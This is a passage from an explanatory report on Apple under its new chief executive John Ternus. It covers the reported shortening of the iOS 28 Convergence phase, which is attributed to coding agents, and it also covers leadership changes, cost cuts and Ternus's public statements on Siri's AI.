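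Apple has also lost people it wanted to keep. In January, MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) reported that at least four AI researchers and a senior Siri executive had left within a few weeks. If Rockwell left too, Apple would have lost two senior Siri leaders in less than two years.

### The new work schedule for iOS 28

The same newsletter describes a change in how Apple develops its software. The company normally divides the work on a new version into three eight-week phases, which mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 28* (2026) calls M1, M2 and M3. Engineers spend the first four weeks of each phase writing new features and the last four on what Apple calls Convergence, combining them into one working system.

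Convergence takes so long because features that work separately often fail when combined. Suppose one team writes a service that lets Siri check an inbox every hour, the Mail team changes how the phone stores messages, and a third team saves power by stopping most software from running at night. Each change passes its own tests, but when they are combined, Siri looks for the mail in the wrong place and stops checking overnight. Engineers have to find such conflicts, decide which team should change its work, and test the result.

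Apple reportedly changed the split to six weeks and two weeks for the first phase of iOS 28 (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple stellt angeblich Entwicklung von iOS 28 um*).

| | Usual phase | First phase of iOS 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and exploring ideas | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Convergence | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Whole phase | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Weeks of new work for each week of Convergence | 1 | 3 |

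The "50% more time" in many accounts is the increase from four weeks to six. The change gives engineers more time to try things, but Apple did not lengthen the phase or bring forward the release of iOS 28. An exploratory project like an agent could benefit a good deal, because a team would have two extra weeks to find out whether an idea works before committing to it. Rechsteiner says employees have welcomed the change.

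Gurman apparently attributes the two weeks to much better coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. TecStudio says these agents increasingly automate integration. When a version fails its tests, an agent can trace the failure to one team's change, write a fix and rerun the tests overnight. In the example above, it could probably find where the Mail team had moved the messages and correct Siri's service by morning.

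It would help less with the conflict over battery life, because an AI system can't decide for two disagreeing teams whether checking for a refund at 3 a.m. is worth the power. Coding agents also help engineers write new features faster, so even more work may have to fit into the shorter Convergence than the table suggests. The accounts don't include measurements of how much time Apple's engineers save.

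Blake (2026) cautions in *Apple's iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up* that Apple has not confirmed the change, which reportedly also covers iPad and Mac software, and that the report describes only the first phase. Later phases may return to the old split, and Apple may not reduce its testing overall. This caution matters particularly for an agent because a fault between two parts of the system could let Siri read something its owner had put off limits. Two weeks may be long enough to get the features running together but too short to find such a fault.

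Several outlets connect the new schedule with Ternus. mobiFlip presents it as the new chief executive's way of doing things, and *Ternus chce szybszych aktualizacji oprogramowania* (Kolacz, 2026) mentions it alongside his pressure on Federighi. The dates make it doubtful that the meeting caused the change. Blake reports that the second phase was due to begin on 9 November, so an eight-week first phase would have started on 14 September, the day iOS 27 came out. The new split differs from the old one only from the fifth week, so Apple had to choose it by about 12 October, possibly before the meeting took place.

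The change happened in Federighi's organisation, almost certainly with his approval, though Ternus could have asked for it in September. It relies on AI to do work that engineers used to do, which does not fit well with the view that Federighi is reluctant to embrace AI. He may, however, trust AI more for writing software than for reading customers' mail.

The timing also makes the meeting more important in practice. In the second phase, Apple was to begin deciding which features would go into iOS 28. If the phases follow one another without a break, that phase ends in early January and the third around 1 March. Ternus therefore pressed Federighi shortly before or as Apple began making these choices, when adding a large feature was still fairly easy.

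### What Ternus has decided and what he is considering

On 29 September, less than a month after Ternus took over, Bloomberg reported that he wanted Apple to run faster with a leaner organisation. The headlines made this sound more settled than it was. *John Ternus plans to accelerate Apple product launches* (Hardy, 2026) calls it a plan in its title, but its summary says only that Ternus reportedly wants more devices more often. *Apple CEO John Ternus Pushes Faster Launches, Leaner Management* (Levytam, 2026) says that he is "considering" more frequent launches and fewer managers, and that job cuts in hardware engineering have begun.

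| Change | Where it stood by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| All hardware under Johny Srouji | Done |
| Siri AI open to every app in a developer preview | Released by Apple on 3 November |
| Job cuts in hardware engineering | Begun, according to Bloomberg |
| Job cuts on Siri's older systems | Carried out, according to press reports |
| More coding time for iOS 28 | Used for one phase, according to Gurman |
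| More launches, outside the usual spring and autumn seasons | Under consideration |
| Leaner management across Apple | Under consideration |
| A faster software roadmap | Demanded by Ternus, according to Gurman's sources |

The hardware changes have gone furthest. MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um* describes a reorganisation that began before Ternus took office, in which Srouji took charge of all hardware and brought its teams closer together. It aims to remove layers between hardware engineers and Apple's leaders, and to have designers and product developers work together more closely. Ternus also brought back Laura Legro, a former vice president of hardware, who became one of his closest confidants. He started with the part of the company he knew best, so he may find software harder to change.

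MacTechNews says Ternus wants products to come out when they are ready rather than at set times of year, which could matter for Siri. The reports are mainly about devices, but software would be easier to release this way because it needs no factories or shops. An agent that missed iOS 28 could arrive in a winter update instead of waiting a year, which would remove one of the better reasons to rush it.

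It is less clear that cutting managers and staff will speed Apple up. Fewer layers of management should shorten the route from an engineer's idea to a decision, which would address one of the complaints about Federighi's organisation. But layoffs take up managers' time and encourage good people to look for other jobs. According to a 4 November headline in iPhone in Canada, Quintet's publication, Apple is also slashing employees' AI budgets as its new chief executive cuts costs. If those budgets pay for coding agents, cutting them would make it harder to meet the schedule Apple is trying out for iOS 28.

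### The November results

Apple was not under financial pressure when Ternus reportedly asked for more speed. On 2 November it announced revenue of about $114.5 billion for the September quarter, up 12% from a year earlier. Ternus ran Apple for only the last month of that quarter, so the figures mostly reflect decisions made under Cook.

Apple's shares fell anyway, as Wheatley reported. Ternus had given analysts few details about agents, but investors also had a good reason to sell that was unrelated to Siri, because Apple had forecast a lower gross margin, mainly due to memory prices. On revenue equal to the September quarter's, the expected drop would cost Apple $2.2 billion to $3.3 billion. Revenue is normally higher in the December quarter, so the actual cost would probably be higher too.

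Memory costs also give Ternus a reason for leaner management other than moving faster. An agent that does more of its work on the phone needs more memory in every phone, and moving the work to Apple's servers means buying memory for those instead. Some of the cuts might have happened under any chief executive who had to protect Apple's profit margin.

### Ternus's public statements

Ternus has sounded much calmer in public than in Gurman's account. Steven Levy of Wired interviewed him in late October, after an event for the new MacBook Pro. Blake reports that Ternus rejected both the idea that Apple was hopelessly behind on Siri and the idea that it was cleverly avoiding the cost of the largest AI models. "I really like where we're at," he said, adding that "we don't want to ship AI for AI's sake."

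The second remark fits a push for speed, since he can want useful features sooner without wanting useless ones. The first is harder to reconcile, because he made it around the time he was reportedly telling Federighi that Apple lacked urgency. He may have meant Apple's overall strategy, including its partnership with Google, rather than its pace. He was also promoting a product that had been out for only six weeks.

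Ternus described a different limit in his September interview, saying the assistant will "kind of resist" attempts to form a relationship with it (Blake, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be Your Friend’*). An agent that chases refunds would fit that description. The interview therefore gives some idea of what kind of agent he would approve, but not of when he would approve it.

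Colleagues have stressed continuity. Srouji told Levy that Apple's culture "is not going to change" and that Ternus had been there for 25 years. Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, praised Ternus's instinct for products. Both had reasons to reassure people, and the new leadership had just given Srouji a much larger job. Their remarks suggest that Ternus won't abandon Apple's position on privacy or start releasing unfinished experiments, but they reveal little about whether he wants to release the same kind of products sooner.

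Speed looks like a consistent priority for Ternus. Reports from September to November mention it in connection with hardware, launch dates and software, and the changes already made in hardware are consistent with this. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the reports came from Bloomberg, so they are not fully independent. Ternus also has other priorities. AppleInsider's *Design is a Jobsian-level focus for John Ternus* (2026) describes him as deeply involved in Apple's design work, and close attention from the top often slows a product down. His involvement could also bring him into conflict with Federighi over design as well as AI, since designers are among the employees who reportedly feel they have too little influence.
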